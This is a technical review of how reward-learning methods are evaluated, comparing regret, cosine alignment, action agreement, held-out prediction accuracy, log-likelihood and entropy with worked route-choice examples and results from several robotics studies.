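*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied expected value difference to a whole posterior. Its method, kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, is for situations with few demonstrations of a new task but many of older tasks whose reward functions are known. To judge a candidate reward function, the learner finds older tasks with similar reward functions and checks how often their experts took actions similar to those in the new demonstrations, in similar states.

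The hardest test was a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It has 46 measurements per patient and 24 possible treatments, and a neural network compressed each combination of patient and treatment into three features. The learner had demonstrations from four older tasks and a varying number from a new one. Mandyam and colleagues repeated the test with four different sets of true weights. For each reward function drawn from the posterior, they trained an agent and measured how much true reward it lost. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrations of the new task, the method's expected value difference was lower than or comparable to that of AVRIL, a faster approximate Bayesian method, including when AVRIL started from a prior based on the older tasks.

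The loss averaged over posterior samples can differ from the loss of the average estimate, just as the two cosine formulas can give different results. Suppose half the samples for the car passenger are (3.5, −1, 2) and half are (4.1, −1, 2). Planning with the first leads to the ring road, which loses nothing, and planning with the second leads to the motorway, which loses 0.6, so the average loss is 0.3. Planning with their mean, (3.8, −1, 2), leads to the ring road, so its loss is zero. If the car acts on the mean, the reported loss should be the loss of the mean.

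A lower expected value difference doesn't imply that the posterior is more concentrated at the true weights, although Mandyam and colleagues take it to imply this. The three routes show why, and so does one of their own tests. On a 5 by 5 grid with a reward only in the top right corner, the posterior mean would still have led an agent to that corner, even though it gave some other squares the wrong reward. Their plot for a fifth set of sepsis weights is better evidence of convergence, because it shows the posterior itself concentrated around the true values.

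Mandyam and colleagues calculated the error bars in the sepsis results as the standard error over rewards sampled from the posterior, so the bars don't measure how much the results would change with a new set of demonstrations.

### The fraction of states with the right action

Action agreement is the share of states in which the learned policy chooses the same action as the expert. Measuring it requires the expert's actions but not the true reward, so it is useful for work with people. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) reported it alongside the true reward in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and warned that it can mislead. One wrong action can be disastrous in a critical state, while in other states several actions are equally good and choosing a different one from the expert loses no reward.

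Their sailing task shows how large the discrepancy can be. A boat has to reach a goal as quickly as possible in a changing wind, and each move carries a penalty equal to the time it takes. The penalty is 100,000 for a move straight into the wind and 1 to 4 for the other directions. Each learner received 5,120 expert trajectories, and Ratia and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs. The expert's reward was −11.76. The bracketed labels in the table refer to two shortcuts for calculating how a change in the weights affects behaviour.

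| Method | Same action as the expert | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (fixed policy) | 93.91% | −11.76 |
| Policy matching (one step) | 93.91% | −416.44 |
| Policy matching (fixed policy) | 91.05% | −2,035.15 |
| Multiplicative weights (fixed policy) | 85.43% | −395.45 |

Maximum likelihood and one-step policy matching had identical agreement, but maximum likelihood lost no measurable reward, while one-step policy matching lost about 405. Multiplicative weights had the lowest agreement of the four methods but still earned more than either version of policy matching. Ratia and colleagues traced most of the lost reward to a few moves into the wind.

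Regret is the better guide to performance here, but its size depends heavily on the penalty of 100,000. If there were no discounting and every lost point came from sailing into the wind, a loss of 405 would mean about four such moves in a thousand voyages. With a penalty of 1,000, the same behaviour would lose only about 4 points. When rare disasters cause most of the loss, experimenters should report how often they happen as well as the average loss.

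### Separating the reward's errors from the optimiser's

The definition of regret assumes that the experimenter can find the best policy for any reward function. That is realistic on a small grid, where Abbeel and Ng used an exact solver. In larger environments, experimenters train an agent instead, and training may not find the best policy. The agent then loses true reward even if the learned reward function is perfect, and the loss looks like an error in that function.

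In the sepsis comparison, Mandyam and colleagues trained new agents on rewards from their own method's posterior. They couldn't do the same for AVRIL, so they scored the agent that AVRIL had trained while learning the reward. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the quality of the agents. The formula also takes the absolute value of the difference, so if an agent trained on the learned reward beats the supposedly optimal one, its advantage counts as an error.

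Training a control agent on the true reward can help separate the loss caused by the estimate from the loss caused by imperfect optimisation. Suppose the best possible value is 2.3, the control agent reaches 2.1, and an agent trained on the learned reward reaches 1.9. The measured regret is 0.4. The control agent loses 0.2 even with the true reward, so the remaining 0.2 can be attributed to the estimate. This split is approximate because some reward functions are easier to optimise than others. A learned reward that guides the agent step by step could even produce better behaviour than the true reward after the same amount of training.

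The result also depends on the type of policy scored. Levine and colleagues scored the policy that always takes the best action, although they model experts as acting partly at random. Scoring partly random policies would have been unfair to methods that don't use that model.

### Testing the reward somewhere else

A regret of zero applies only to the environment in which the experimenter measured it. The estimates (3.9, −1, 2) and (0.2, −3, 0.5) both have zero regret while the ring road is open. If roadworks close it, the first estimate leads to the motorway and a regret of 0.3, while the second leads to the village road and still has zero regret.

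Levine and colleagues tested each learned reward in the original environment and in four new random ones, and repeated each test eight times. One test used a grid of 32 by 32 squares scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was positive within three squares of one colour and two squares of another, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. Other colours didn't affect it. The objects moved in the new environments, so a learner that had memorised good locations would fail. Their method can learn such combinations of features, and with 16 or more demonstrations it performed as well as the true reward and generalised well to new layouts. A method restricted to weighted sums of features did worse because the effect of one colour depends on the other.

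Random environments still test only the kinds of change the experimenter thought to include. Zhao and colleagues prove guarantees for transferring a learned reward, but only to environments sufficiently similar to the original. They also propose a stricter comparison, the largest difference over all policies between a policy's value under one reward function and its value under the other.

A learner can value the best policy correctly and still choose a worse one. If it values the ring road correctly at 2.3 but values the motorway at 2.5 instead of its true 1.7, the car takes the motorway and loses 0.6. Zhao and colleagues rule this out by also requiring that the learned reward never exceed the true one. Underestimating the motorway would do no harm, because the car would still take the ring road.

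### Final and cumulative regret

All of these experiments measure final regret, the loss from acting on the estimate that the learner has reached after a given amount of data. Cumulative regret adds up the losses while learning is still under way:

cumulative regret = regret on day 1 + regret on day 2 + … + regret on day n

Suppose one learner sends the passenger along the village road every day, losing 0.3 each time. A second learner chooses the motorway for six days, losing 0.6 each time, and then switches permanently to the ring road. After ten days the first learner has the lower cumulative regret, 3.0 against 3.6, but its final regret is 0.3 and the second learner's is zero. Their cumulative regrets are equal after 12 days, and from then on the second learner's is lower.

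Final regret is the appropriate measure if the passenger answers questions about simulated rides before the car drives her, and cumulative regret is appropriate if she is in the car while it learns. Whether she is in the car also changes which queries are worth asking, because a bad ride that reveals a lot about her preferences does her almost no harm in simulation but adds to her losses on the road. If the learner chooses its queries to reduce regret, its designer therefore has to specify which kind of regret to reduce.

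## A test of whether close weights mean good behaviour

In simulation studies of robots that learn from people, most measures score either the estimated weights (e.g. cosine alignment) or the resulting behaviour (e.g. regret). In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) asked whether a good score of either kind reliably shows that a robot has learned what its user wants. They worked through a small path-planning example, stated two worst-case theorems, and measured how closely the scores agree in three robot tasks.

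### Two estimates and two goals

In the example, a robot drives at constant speed along a Dubins path, the shortest path for a vehicle that cannot turn more sharply than a given radius. The planner can choose the radius within limits. The reward depends on the length of the path and the squared jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) summed along it. Both lower the reward, so it is always below zero.

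The user's true weights on length and jerk are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4). They miss the true weights by the same amount in opposite directions, so both have a cosine of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01. Their rewards differ:

| Weights used | Reward, first goal | Relative reward | Reward, second goal | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | −5.84 | 1 | −3.39 | 1 |
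| Estimate A | −5.92 | 0.98 | −3.56 | 0.95 |
| Estimate B | −6.36 | 0.92 | −3.39 | 1 |

When rewards are negative, relative reward is the best reward divided by the reward obtained. For the first goal, A loses 0.08 and B loses 0.52. When the goal moves, A loses 0.17 and B loses nothing, so the ranking of the two estimates reverses.

The published table has two entries that look like misprints, though neither affects the argument. It gives the squared error of the true weights as 0.01, but that error must be 0. It also gives B's relative reward for the second goal as 0.1, but B's reward equals the best reward there, so the ratio must be 1.

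The rewards show what B got wrong on the way to the first goal. B's path is 0.52 worse than the best path under the true weights, but at least as good under B's own weights, so it must be at least 2.1 units shorter and have at least 3.1 units more jerk. A short, rough path was available, and a little extra weight on length was enough to make the planner choose it. The cosine doesn't depend on which paths are available, so it can't reflect the difference between A and B.

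### Reward as a step function of the estimate

If the estimate is fixed and the true weights vary, the robot's path stays the same and the path's true reward changes linearly. If the true weights are fixed and the estimate varies, the true reward usually stays constant for a while, then jumps when a different path becomes the best one under the estimate.

The car passenger with true weights (1, −1, 2) and three routes shows these steps. Suppose the learner has the weights on drift and gap right and only the weight on speed is uncertain:

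| Estimated weight on speed | Route taken | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Village road | 2.0 |
| 0.25 to 4 | Ring road | 2.3 |
| Above 4 | Motorway | 1.7 |

The true weight on speed is 1. Overestimating it by 2.9 costs her nothing, while underestimating it by 0.8 costs her 0.3.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, define an equivalence region as a set of weights that all lead to the same best path. They planned routes through an industrial site with up to 52 user-defined rules, such as one-way roads and areas to avoid, and found that the regions varied drastically in size. They proved that counting the regions is computationally intractable, so in practice they found them by sampling. If the true weights lie in a large region, an estimate can be far from them and still have zero regret. But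 if the region is small, even an estimate very close to the true weights may fall outside it and lead to a different best path.

Behaviour can also change in steps when a planner has no fixed list of paths. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot passing an obstacle. Over a range of weights, the robot takes the tightest path the obstacle allows, and switches to the other side only when the weight on length is high enough.

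Such jumps don't occur when the estimate stays the same and the person changes. In *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) proved that the best obtainable cost varies continuously with the true weights if the features are bounded. They also proved that the regret of a fixed estimate is a convex function of the true weights. An estimate that is right for one person therefore gets gradually worse for others as their preferences get further from hers.

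With a finite list of paths, any estimate close enough to the true weights picks the best path. The passenger's true weights are 17 degrees from the nearest boundary, where the ring road and the village road are equally good, so any estimate with a cosine above 0.957 sends her along the ring road, with zero regret. Somebody whose true weights lie right beside that boundary would need a much higher cosine to be sure of the best route. But she would lose very little if the estimate landed just across the boundary, since the two routes are almost equally good for her.

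### How much reward a small weight error can lose

In their first theorem, Wilde and Alonso-Mora state that the reward lost by acting on the estimate is unbounded for any cosine below 1. Taken at face value, this means that even a cosine of 0.999 would not limit the loss.

Suppose path P is L units shorter than path Q but has 0.8L more jerk. P is better by 0.1L under the true weights (0.5, 0.5), but Q is better by 0.08L under estimate A (0.4, 0.6). The robot therefore takes Q and loses 0.1L, which grows without limit as L grows.

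The example works only if L is free to grow, and this is true in general. Let T* be the best trajectory under the true weights and T̂ the best under the estimate, and let Δ = φ(T*) − φ(T̂) be the difference in their features. Then:

- regret = w*·Δ, by definition
- ŵ·Δ ≤ 0, because T̂ is the best trajectory under ŵ
- regret ≤ w*·Δ − ŵ·Δ = (w* − ŵ)·Δ ≤ |w* − ŵ| × D

D is the largest distance between the feature vectors of any two available trajectories. If both weight vectors have length 1, the distance between them is √(2(1 − m)), where m is the cosine, so:

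regret ≤ √(2(1 − m)) × D

The limit is 0.45D at a cosine of 0.90, 0.32D at 0.95 and 0.14D at 0.99. If the true weights have a fixed length, the loss can therefore be unbounded only if the features are unbounded. In many tasks the features are bounded. For example, a car can travel only a limited distance in five seconds.

For the passenger, the motorway and the village road are the most dissimilar routes, which gives a D of 0.73. Her true weights have length 2.45 and the limit on her loss scales with that length, so at a cosine of 0.95 she can lose at most about 0.56. She would lose 0.6 on the motorway, so a system with an estimate that close could choose the village road but never the motorway.

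We can also calculate the limit for a real robot. In their 2021 work on slider feedback, Wilde and colleagues list eight features for a robot that serves drinks. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the robot carries one of three drinks at a time, so no two trajectories can be more than √7, or 2.65, apart. At a cosine of 0.95 and weights of length 1, the regret is at most 0.84. For a user with eight equal weights, a trajectory's reward can be as high as 2.12, and if her best trajectory reaches that, the robot's choice will give her at least 60% of it. If a user's best trajectory has a reward of only 0.84, the robot's choice could give her no reward at all and still be within the limit.

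Relative reward can therefore be poor even when regret is small, if the best reward is small compared with D. Suppose the only two trajectories have features (0.1, 0.1) and (−1, 1). Their rewards are 0.1 and 0 under the true weights (0.5, 0.5), but 0.1 and 0.2 under estimate A, so the system picks the second. The relative reward is then 0, although the regret is only 0.1 and the cosine between the estimated and true weights is 0.98.

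This limit describes the worst case, and the average over many people is much better. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) studies decisions based on forecast costs, such as when to charge a battery. The same mathematics applies to choosing the best of a finite set of trajectories under a linear reward. If the true weights vary smoothly across a population, an error of size ε changes the decision only for people within about ε of a boundary. Their share of the population and the amount each of them loses are both proportional to ε, so the average regret is proportional to ε². Tests on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube gave exponents between 1.98 and 2.02 for small errors, and the fit worsened as the errors grew.

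For vectors of length 1, ε² equals 2(1 − m). Near a cosine of 1, halving 1 − m should therefore roughly halve the average regret, even though each individual's regret changes in jumps. The regret from an error also depends on the error's direction, because only the part that points across a boundary can change a decision. Two learners with the same average cosine can therefore differ in average regret.

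### Random weights in three robot tasks

Wilde and Alonso-Mora then tested how closely cosine and relative reward agree. They used a Dubins robot with a third feature for closeness to people, the driving simulator with its usual four features, and the drink-serving robot with eight. For each task they drew 100 weight vectors, sampling each weight uniformly between 0 and 1. They picked users' true weights from these 100 vectors and treated all 100 as possible estimates, without running any learning.

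They calculated the correlation between the cosine and the relative reward of the 100 estimates for each user and each planning instance, such as a particular start and goal. They repeated this with 40 random seeds, which gave 1,000 pairs of user and instance. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the relationship fits a straight line, and the Spearman coefficient measures only how closely the two scores agree on the order of the estimates. The right-hand half of the table compares an estimate's relative reward in one instance with its relative reward in others.

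| Task | Cosine and reward: mean Pearson (range) | Mean Spearman | Training and test reward: mean Pearson (range) | Mean Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins path | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.50 | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.56 | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) | 0.76 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.42 | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) | 0.80 |

A Pearson correlation of 0.45 means that a straight line through the points accounts for about a fifth of the variation in reward. The ranges are more striking than the means. Cosine predicted reward almost perfectly for some users in some instances, but for others the correlation was negative, so estimates closer to the true weights tended to earn less reward.

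Plots for five users in five instances show that the relationship between cosine and reward varies. In some, reward rises roughly in line with the cosine. Others come from easy instances, where most estimates with a cosine above 0.5 earn close to the best reward, so the cosine makes them look much worse than they are. In a third group, reward stays low until the cosine is very high, which is more worrying for anyone relying on cosine. For one Dubins user, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 scored below 0.25 on reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora normalised the rewards in each plot, so 0.25 probably means a quarter of the way from the worst sampled result to the best, which is less alarming than a quarter of the best reward. The remaining plots have little or no visible structure.

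Because cosine depends on the units of the features, a different choice of units could have produced stronger or weaker correlations from identical behaviour.

### From training to test environments

In their second theorem, Wilde and Alonso-Mora state that even if an estimate earns a good relative reward in a training environment, there are test environments where its relative reward has no lower bound better than 0. Many different weights can earn the same good training score.

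The theorem uses only the training score. Knowing the true weights, as in a simulation, sometimes allows a better guarantee. Suppose every feature is a cost, like length and jerk, and every weight is positive. Estimate A's weights are 0.8 and 1.2 times the true ones. Its estimated cost for any path is therefore between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true cost, and the path with the lowest estimated cost has a true cost at most 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times the lowest possible. A's relative reward is therefore at least 0.67 in every environment with these features. Unlike the cosine, this guarantee doesn't depend on the units, because changing a feature's units multiplies its true and estimated weights by the same factor. But the guarantee becomes worthless if the estimate puts almost no weight on something the user cares about. Training might never expose such an error, for instance if all the good paths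 in training were equally smooth.

In the experiment, the reward from one instance was a good predictor of the reward in another for serving drinks, and a weaker one for the other tasks. The median correlation for serving drinks was 0.91 but the lowest was −0.21, so a single test instance would usually have been enough for that task but would occasionally have been badly misleading.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the link between training and test as weak for both the Dubins robot and driving. That is fair for the Dubins robot, but for driving the mean Spearman correlation was 0.76 and the median 0.83, so the estimates mostly kept their order even though the size of the differences changed. An experimenter who only wants to know which of two estimates is better could learn more from one driving scene than one would expect from the Pearson correlation. However, in two of the five plotted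 driving instances, almost every estimate was close to optimal for four of the five users, so instances like these can't be used to tell a good learner from a poor one.

The usual remedy is to score each estimate in several test environments. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest deliberately including some difficult ones, because the worst result over a well-chosen set could put an upper limit on the error in other environments, which random test environments cannot do. Since many weights do equally well in training, they also propose choosing as the estimate the weights whose worst result in test environments is best. They did not test either idea.

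### Estimates from real learners

The experiment measured how cosine and reward are related among random guesses, but a learner's estimates differ from random guesses in at least two ways.

Learned weights are usually closer to a user's true weights than random vectors are. With eight positive weights, only a few random vectors in 100 are likely to have a cosine above 0.95 with a given user's weights. The correlations therefore mostly describe estimates less accurate than a good learner's. They are weak evidence about the range from 0.95 to 1, where experimenters often need to compare learners.

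A learner's errors are also not random. An answer gives information about the weights only to the extent that the two trajectories differ. Where the available trajectories barely differ, the learner stays uncertain, but mistakes there lose little reward as long as the same trajectories are on offer. A learned estimate may therefore earn more than a random one with the same cosine. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner inferred how simulated agents weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency when choosing routes. The learned policies closely matched the original ones, but in some cases the weights on sustainability and efficiency were clearly wrong. When values are correlated, a weight that is too high on one can offset a weight that is too low on another, and the learner can't detect the error from the agents'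 behaviour.

Wilde and colleagues recorded both scores for real learners on a driving task with ten features. The simulated users either moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred a trajectory or made a plain choice, with "about equal" as an option. The queries were random, or chosen to be informative about the weights (information gain), or chosen so that confusing the two trajectories would be costly (maximum regret). These are the averages after 20 queries:

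| Learner | Cosine | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slider, information gain | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Choice, information gain | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Slider, random queries | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Slider, maximum regret | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Choice, maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Choice, random queries | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The slider learner with maximum-regret queries came fourth on cosine but tied for first on reward, so reporting only cosine would have placed it well below a learner that earned no more reward. Otherwise, the two measures rank the learners similarly, and the correlation across the six rows is about 0.8. This is much higher than the correlations for individual users in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's experiment, though it rests on very few rows. Averaging over 284 runs per learner presumably smooths out the jumps that make reward hard to predict for a single person. The perfect rewards also apply only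 to the driving task where the learners were tested.

Learned rewards can also fail in ways that random weights don't reproduce. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) compared the learned and true rewards of 400 withheld demonstrations, pair by pair. A robot trained on a reward function that agreed better with the true reward did not necessarily behave better. One possible cause is an error in a few critical situations, which hardly affects agreement over whole demonstrations but can ruin training.

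Random estimates therefore can't show whether a real learner's cosine overstates or understates how well it behaves. To find out, experimenters would have to record both scores for every simulated user in several environments, and publish the relationship between the scores as well as their averages.

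## Predicting held-out choices when the true weights are unknown

Cosine alignment and regret both require the true reward, which experimenters have only for simulated users. With a real person, they can set aside some of her answers, train the learner on the rest, and check how well it predicts the answers they set aside. The same test works for neural networks, which can represent a reward function with millions of parameters. No single parameter stands for a preference such as liking speed. Swapping two of a network's internal units changes the order of its parameters but none of the rewards, so two networks can assign identical rewards even if their parameters differ when compared one by one.

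### Accuracy and log-likelihood

Prediction accuracy is the share of held-out answers for which the learner gives the higher reward to the option the person chose. Held-out log-likelihood also reflects how much probability the learner gave to her choice:

log-likelihood = (1/N) Σ ln P(answerᵢ | learner)

N is the number of held-out answers. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A learner that is always certain and always right scores 0, and one that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. The score has no lower limit, because the logarithm approaches negative infinity as the probability approaches zero.

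Suppose three learners predict the same ten answers, and each is equally confident about all of its predictions:

| Learner | Confidence in each prediction | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.80 | 80% | −0.50 |
| Bold | 0.99 | 80% | −0.93 |
| Very bold | 0.999 | 90% | −0.69 |

The cautious and bold learners have the same accuracy, but the bold one has a worse log-likelihood than a coin toss because each of its two mistakes subtracts 4.6 nats. The very bold learner has the highest accuracy but a lower log-likelihood than the cautious one, so accuracy and log-likelihood can rank learners in opposite orders.

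In a linear model, the cautious and bold learners might differ only in the length of their weight vectors. Multiplying the cautious learner's weights by 3.3 turns each probability of 0.80 into 0.99 without changing which option it predicts. Accuracy and cosine alignment don't depend on length, but log-likelihood penalises a length that overstates or understates how consistently the person chooses. Accuracy is more relevant if a car only has to pick the best route, and log-likelihood is more relevant if the system uses its probabilities, for instance to decide whether to ask another question.

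Accuracy can't replace regret either. Among the car passenger's three routes, the estimate (3.9, −1, 2) wrongly ranks the motorway above the village road, so it gets only two of the three pairs right, but its regret is zero because it still ranks the ring road first. The estimate (0.2, −3, 0.5) gets all three pairs right, although its cosine with her true weights is only 0.56.

### The noise ceiling

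Suppose the passenger picks the better option 90% of the time on every pair. Even a learner that knows her true weights will then mispredict a tenth of her answers, so accuracy can't exceed 90% in the long run. If the learner gives the better option a probability q, its expected log-likelihood is

0.9 ln q + 0.1 ln(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.9, where it equals −0.325 nats, so no learner can average above that ceiling over many answers. A score of −0.40 is about 80% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. On a short test, a learner can beat the ceiling by luck, because the passenger gets through five questions without a mistake 59% of the time.

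The ceiling is higher if 90% is only her average. Suppose she always picks the better option on 80% of pairs and guesses on the other 20%, where the options look alike to her. She still picks the better option 90% of the time, but a learner that can identify the pairs she guesses on can predict all her other choices with certainty. Its expected score is 0.2 × ln 0.5, or −0.14. The ceiling therefore can't be calculated from her overall error rate alone.

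Experimenters can estimate a real person's consistency by asking some questions twice. Someone who picks the better option 90% of the time on every pair, with independent errors, repeats her answer 82% of the time. If she remembers her first answer, she will appear more consistent than she is.

### Gaussian-process rewards and ten golf players

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) needed to measure prediction because their reward model has no weights. The model is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. It also allows the reward to rise and then fall as a feature increases, so it can represent a passenger who likes moderate speed.

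Bıyık and colleagues compared three learners in simulated driving and ball tossing: a Gaussian process that chose informative queries, one with random queries, and a linear model that chose informative queries. The simulated users made random errors, and their true rewards were either linear or quadratic in the features. After up to 200 queries, the learners predicted the users' answers on separate test trajectories. They ran each experiment five times.

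When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted better, and the linear model's accuracy and log-likelihood varied widely between runs. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. Choosing queries rather than asking them at random improved both accuracy and log-likelihood. Bıyık and colleagues describe no case in which one learner had better accuracy and the other had better log-likelihood.

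The test answers in these simulations contained no errors, so log-likelihood on them is a poor test of whether the learner has judged the user's consistency correctly. If a user would pick the better option 60% of the time, a predicted probability of 0.6 for that option is correct but scores only −0.51, because the test answer is always the better option. A more confident prediction would score higher.

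The study with people used the mini-golf robot. Ten people each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order, with 15 used to train each learner and five random ones used for testing. The robot then played the shot that each learner ranked highest, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

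| Learner | Accuracy (± standard error) | Rating of the shot (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen queries | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear model, chosen queries | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The Gaussian process with chosen queries was significantly better than the others on both measures (p < 0.05). The other two learners had equal accuracy, but people rated the linear model's shots 1.7 points lower. Bıyık and colleagues report no test of that difference, and with ten people it could partly be chance. Another plausible explanation is that a linear reward favours shots near the corners, so the linear model can predict many comparisons and still be unable to aim at a target in the middle.

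The accuracies rest on only 50 test answers in total, so 0.74 and 0.62 correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions. An experimenter can learn very little about one person from five answers. If the two learners' results were independent, making a gap of 0.12 twice its standard error for a single person would take about 120 test answers per learner, far more than the 15 questions that trained each one.

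### Log-likelihood alongside cosine alignment

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, the 2024 journal version of Bıyık and Sadigh's work on asking ten queries at a time, added held-out log-likelihood as a measure alongside cosine alignment, citing Wilde and Alonso-Mora's criticism of alignment. It rejects regret as the alternative because it is about learning a reward function, not optimising behaviour for one.

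The journal version also introduced a way of picking each batch based on a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of dissimilar items. The experiments used five simulated robot tasks and users who made no errors. The comparison of batch methods used 100 random true weight vectors per task. Each run had 60 queries, or 90 for landing a spacecraft. The new method had the best alignment in every task except the spacecraft landing, where successive elimination did best. These rankings and their significance tests use only the area under the alignment curve.

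The paper plots both measures for the new method, random queries, and a method that computes one query at a time. Over the first four minutes of computing, the new method did better than the other two on both measures. Much of that lead comes from speed. In the driving task, the one-at-a-time method took 36 seconds per query, while the batch methods took about 3.

The text describes no case in which alignment and log-likelihood ranked the methods differently. This is only weak evidence that the two measures are interchangeable, because all the true rewards were linear, the learner had the right features and the users were perfectly consistent. Under those conditions, both scores probably depended mostly on the direction of the weights. The measures are more likely to disagree when the features are wrong or the person is inconsistent. The paper didn't apply log-likelihood to the ten people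 from the 2018 study, for whom alignment was unavailable.

### Choosing the validation set

A validation set is the held-out answers a learner has to predict, and its mix of easy and hard pairs can decide which learner scores higher. Suppose one learner correctly predicts 98% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, and another predicts 94% and 70%. If 80% of the pairs are easy, the first learner scores higher, with 90.4% to the second's 89.2%. If half are easy, the second scores higher, with 82% to the first's 79%.

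Easy test pairs can hide differences between methods, as a simulation in *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper's method trains a reward function on a few human labels and many cheaper labels from another model, the teacher, whose preferences are somewhat wrong. The simulation used a reward with 20 features, 50 labels from the simulated human and 5,000 from the teacher. The 10,000 test pairs were split at the median difference in true reward. On the easy half, where the differences were larger, all the methods that used the teacher's labels performed similarly. The new method's advantage came mainly from the hard half.

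Hard pairs aren't automatically the better test, because accuracy counts every error equally regardless of how much reward it loses. A mistake on a hard pair loses little because the two options are nearly equal in reward, while a mistake on an easy pair is rarer but loses more.

Random pairs can also be a poor sample. Bıyık and colleagues generated trajectories from random actions, so in most of them the car barely moved or the tossing robot missed its object. They therefore thinned the test set by rejecting any trajectory whose features were too close to those of one already accepted. They warn that scores vary a lot if the test set keeps too few trajectories. If it keeps too many, dull trajectories dominate again, which can make random querying look as good as choosing queries, or better. Thinning also gives crashes as much weight as good driving. If the car will only ever choose between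 sensible routes, comparisons between those routes are more informative about how it will perform.

The learner's own queries are an especially misleading test. Bıyık and colleagues choose questions whose answers the learner can't predict but the person should find easy. The learner's success rate on its next question can therefore stay near 50% even as it gets better at predicting ordinary pairs. Two learners that choose different questions also face different tests. Asking everyone random questions set aside for testing avoids both problems, but it uses up answers that could have gone into training.

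### Falling entropy

Experimenters can also track the learner's uncertainty, which requires neither the true weights nor held-out answers. The usual measure is the entropy of the posterior:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

Entropy is high when many candidate weights have similar probabilities, and zero when one candidate has all the probability. The method in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* chooses queries by how much their answers are expected to reduce entropy.

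The passenger's learner began with three equally likely candidates, so its entropy was ln 3, or 1.10. Her two correct answers reduced it to 1.07 and then 0.94, and raised the probability of her true weights from 0.33 to 0.59. If she had picked the worse option both times, entropy would have fallen to 1.05 and then 0.97, but the probability of her true weights would have dropped to 0.12. Somebody watching only the entropy would have seen nearly the same progress in both cases.

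A single surprising answer can raise entropy, but under the learner's model of the person, the next answer will on average lower it or leave it unchanged. Entropy can therefore keep falling even if that model is wrong and the posterior is concentrating on the wrong weights. Low entropy means that the remaining candidates are similar to one another. Testing whether they describe the person well requires something outside the posterior, such as held-out answers. If entropy keeps falling while held-out log-likelihood stays near −0.69, the experimenter should suspect the features or the model of the person, unless her answers really are close to random.

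With continuous weights, entropy also depends on the units of the features. Measuring the gap between cars in metres instead of tens of metres makes the gap's weight ten times smaller and lowers the entropy by 2.3 nats, although the learner knows nothing more. The units don't affect how much the entropy drops from one query to the next, so experimenters should report that drop instead of the absolute level.

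### Accuracy, weight error and log-loss in one simulation

Frankel and colleagues knew the true weights in their simulation, so they could measure accuracy, squared weight error and log-loss (log-likelihood with the sign reversed) on the same learners. They published only the accuracy results. They write that the results for the other two measures show consistent trends and are available on request.

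Consistent trends across the measures are plausible but not guaranteed, because weight error and log-loss favour weight vectors of different lengths. Frankel and colleagues generated the simulated human's labels by adding noise to the difference in reward. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, while the difference typically has a size of about 6, so the labels are very consistent. A Boltzmann model can match that consistency only with weights about 3.6 times as long as w*. Those weights would have the lowest log-loss and perfect accuracy, but their squared weight error would be nearly seven times that of an all-zero estimate. Training lasted only 2,000 small steps, which may have stopped the weights from growing that long. If Frankel and colleagues had published all three measures, readers could have checked whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order.

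Frankel and colleagues describe roughly 30% of the pairs as ambiguous, meaning that noise can change the label, but noise of the stated size would flip only about 2.5% of labels. The noise ceiling is therefore about 97.5%, the rate at which a learner with the true weights would agree with the noisy labels. This makes the test much easier than the description suggests.

They also trained a language model to judge responses and tested its accuracy on four outside validation sets. Their method's accuracy ranged from 61% to 69% across the sets, but it came first on all four, and the three alternatives always ranked in the same order.

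### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then use it to improve the language model. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with ranked responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the probability that the reward model and the true reward rank a random pair of responses in the same order. This probability depends on where the pairs come from. During training, the reward model scores only the language model's current responses to the training prompts. If these differ substantially from the benchmark responses, benchmark accuracy may be a misleading measure of how well the reward model works in training.

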